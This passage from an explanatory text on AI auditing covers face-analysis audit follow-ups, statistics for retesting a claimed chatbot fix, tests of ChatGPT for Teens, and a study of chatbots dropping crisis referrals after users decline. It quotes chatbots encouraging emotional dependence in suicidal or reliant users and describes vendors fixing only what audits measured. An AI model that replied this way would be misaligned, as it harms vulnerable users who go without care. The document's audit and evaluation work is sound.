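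The comparison has weaknesses. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. Two companies are a small comparison group, and Kairos had publicly discussed the first audit, so the audit had some effect on it. Even so, this is much better evidence that an audit caused a change than the 25 credited responses in the Belfer Center count, which have no comparison group.

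Amazon's later results strengthen the case. After Raji and Buolamwini named Amazon, it released an updated API, and *Saving Face* (2020) measured a gap of only 0.5 points on the same task. Microsoft's gap was 0.25 points, while Clarifai, another company, had a gap of 19.1. These figures aren't strictly comparable with those in the table because the photographs were different. Amazon and Microsoft both had large gaps on other face-analysis tasks, which suggests that they had mainly fixed what the audits measured.

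The repeat test also shows why outsiders shouldn't rely on a company's own measurement of a fix. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers that its system gave with more than 99% confidence, so a customer who used every answer would have seen an error rate closer to the higher figure.

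### How to retest a claimed fix

Suppose the developer tells the health charity that a new snapshot gives safer medical advice. The charity repeats its 500 conversations and finds 2 harmful ones, compared with 6 before. As in its earlier comparison of two models, the difference could easily be chance. If the model had not changed, each of the eight failures would be equally likely to fall in either round. Eight coin tosses split 6–2 or more unevenly about 29% of the time (74 of 256 possible sequences). If the count had fallen from 6 to 1, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance 12.5% of the time. A fall from 6 to 0 would be more convincing, because chance would produce a split that uneven only about 3% of the time.

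The charity therefore needs a larger sample. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with a 5% false-alarm rate, each round needs about this many conversations:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate of harmful conversations before the fix and p₂ the rate after it. To detect a halving from 1.2% to 0.6%, the charity needs about 3,900 conversations per round. On GPT-6.2 Astra, each round would cost about $835, but two nurses would need a combined 650 hours to read it, so the charity would have to use an automatic grader as a first filter. Its original 500 conversations with the old snapshot are too few, so it also has to run more before the developer retires that snapshot.

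Resending only the six conversations that failed would give the charity a misleading result, because it picked them for having failed. In its earlier replays, only one of them failed often, in 60 of 100 runs. If the charity sent each of the six once more to the unchanged model, it should expect less than one failure on average, so the developer could appear to have fixed at least five of them without doing anything.

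Replaying the worst conversation 100 times is still a quick way to check that particular bug. A drop from 60 failures to 30 would almost certainly be real. It would say little about the rest of the model's medical advice, so a full retest needs several parts:

| Part of the retest | What the charity runs | What a bad result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | The conversations it sent to the developer | The fix fails even on the reported cases |
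| Fresh prompts | New conversations about the same kinds of question, which the developer has not seen | The developer corrected only the reported cases |
| Neighbouring harms | Questions about allergies, pregnancy or children's doses, and the original questions in other languages | The model has the same fault elsewhere |
| Ordinary questions | 200 harmless questions that the old snapshot usually answered | The new snapshot avoids harm by refusing too much |
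| Comparison model | The same conversations with another company's model, before and after the fix | If that model improved just as much, the charity's report may not be the cause |

The main result should come from the fresh prompts, because the developer may have trained the new snapshot on the originals. The charity should run both snapshots at the same time and mix the transcripts, so the nurses don't know which snapshot wrote each reply. Otherwise, a change in how strictly the nurses judge could look like a change in the model.

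Harms similar to the one reported are easy to overlook. Google announced in 2020 that it had fixed a bias in its translation service, which tended to choose "he" or "she" based on job stereotypes. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) notes that the problem reappeared in 2021 with other languages. A retest of only the languages in the original complaint would have missed it.

Wrongful refusals are usually cheaper to measure because they are more common. If the old snapshot refuses 2 of the 200 ordinary questions and the new one refuses 10, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

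Testing the comparison model takes the most extra work. If the charity's model improves from 1.2% to 0.6% while the other company's improves from 1% to 0.5%, the most likely explanation is that models in general are getting better. But both changes have a margin of error, so showing that one model improved more than the other would take roughly twice as many conversations with each model as detecting a change in one.

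### ChatGPT for Teens, before and after launch

Repeated tests of chatbots have found improvements. Common Sense Media (2025), an American group that reviews media and technology for children, reported in October that ChatGPT's safeguards had improved, though it still rated the product "High Risk". A month later, the group found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but all four still failed to respond properly to many other mental health conditions.

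On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study tools for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had just tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts, so it ran the same prompts again after the launch. Its October report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from each round. The testers used the app because the new protections apply to accounts there.

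Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists identified 201 mental-health prompts that called for a crisis resource. The replies to those prompts changed as follows:

| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
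| Suggested talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

If the prompts were independent, chance alone would produce a change as large as the one in hotline referrals about 2% of the time, and one as large as the three-point fall in the third row nearly half the time. The evidence that ChatGPT changed the kind of help it suggested is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it offered help less often. However, many of the prompts belonged to related sequences, which makes all of these results less certain.

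The averages also combine changes in opposite directions. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. Before the launch, nearly every reply contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was safe, but afterwards only 13% of replies contained one. The clinical reviewers still judged much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before.

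On 168 prompts about teenage development, most of ChatGPT's replies were effectively the same as before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. It still told a user whose friends were worried about how much the user talked to it, "You don't have to stop talking to me," although OpenAI's updated policy says the model should not encourage emotional dependence. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media as saying that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one.

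The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges it can't tell whether the teen settings caused the changes it found, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September. Sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both rounds would have made it easier to separate the two explanations.

### OpenAI's objections to the test

OpenAI said the test did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice. Its main objections, as Fried reports in *Not safe for kids* (2026), were these:

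| Subject | What the testers found | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Parental alerts | No alerts from more than a dozen new accounts, after up to an hour of explicit talk about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | Much of the testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours |
| Age prediction | Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version during seven days of testing, even when the user claimed to be 13 | The system looks for several signals and can take up to two weeks |
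| Hotlines | ChatGPT named them less often | Larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 |
| Study Hours, when new chats start in tutoring mode | Teenagers can leave the mode by deleting a prefix | OpenAI designed it to be flexible |

OpenAI's reply about age prediction is persuasive because the testers stopped after half the time the system may need. Its reply about alerts is only partly persuasive. The institute found that some of its accounts had passed the three-hour mark OpenAI gave it, yet none had produced an alert. It did not report how many accounts had passed that mark, and if only six had, alerts could still work in up to 39% of similar cases.

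The two claims about hotlines could both be true. If more teenagers talked to ChatGPT about suicide in September, it could have displayed more hotline numbers overall but in a smaller share of crisis conversations. OpenAI would have to publish the share as well as the total to settle this. More testing would not resolve the dispute about Study Hours, because it concerns what the feature is for.

ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. The group still gave ChatGPT the worst rating on its five-level scale, although the funding could make its ratings more lenient.

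The institute had also shown OpenAI a draft before publication, and OpenAI has since added the three-hour requirement to a help page. Parents now have a more accurate description of the alerts, but the edit doesn't make an alert more likely in a crisis.

### Does an improvement survive the next release?

A fix in one model may not carry over to its successor. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots through an API in September. In each of 2,550 scripted conversations, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts. The user declined outside help each time the chatbot recommended it, up to ten times, and then changed the subject.

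Every chatbot recommended outside help in every conversation, 99.7% of the time in its first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. When a user told Claude Opus 5 that they would rather keep talking to it, it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It asked whether the user was safe but no longer suggested a crisis line.

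The researchers could compare older and newer versions of five of the chatbots, and in all five the newer version gave up sooner. The average number of refusals that OpenAI's two models withstood fell by about half. The Claude models had little room to get worse, because even the older versions usually stopped at once.

Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services, and safety tests also concentrate on whether a chatbot makes that first referral. The chatbots did this almost perfectly, but the newer versions got worse at persisting, a related behaviour that few people test. This resembles the face-analysis results, in which Amazon and Microsoft did best on the task that outsiders had publicly audited. But Nepal and colleagues can't say why the newer versions persisted less.

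No one knows how persistent a chatbot should be. Repeating a hotline number ten times may not help someone who has already refused it. When the chatbots urged the user to seek outside help, they asked what was stopping the user in only 2% of replies. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most persistent chatbot, asked about the user's safety in fewer than 1% of its replies after the subject changed. The researchers used no system prompt, so the companies' own apps may respond differently.

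Even a lasting drop in the failure rate may not reduce total harm. If the rate halves while the number of conversations triples, there will be 50% more harmful replies. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) applied this reasoning to OpenAI's published results for GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-5. Under simplifying assumptions, it estimated that use had grown faster than the rate of undesired replies about suicide and self-harm had fallen.

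The charity can watch for a relapse much more cheaply than it can prove a modest improvement. Suppose the developer's fix has reduced the rate of harmful conversations to 0.1%. The charity could run 500 fresh conversations on each new release, for about $107 in API charges on Astra, and investigate if three or more are harmful. If the rate is still 0.1%, this rule will raise a false alarm about 1.4% of the time. If the rate has returned to 1.2%, the rule will catch it 94% of the time. It would miss a smaller relapse, to 0.3%, about four times in five.
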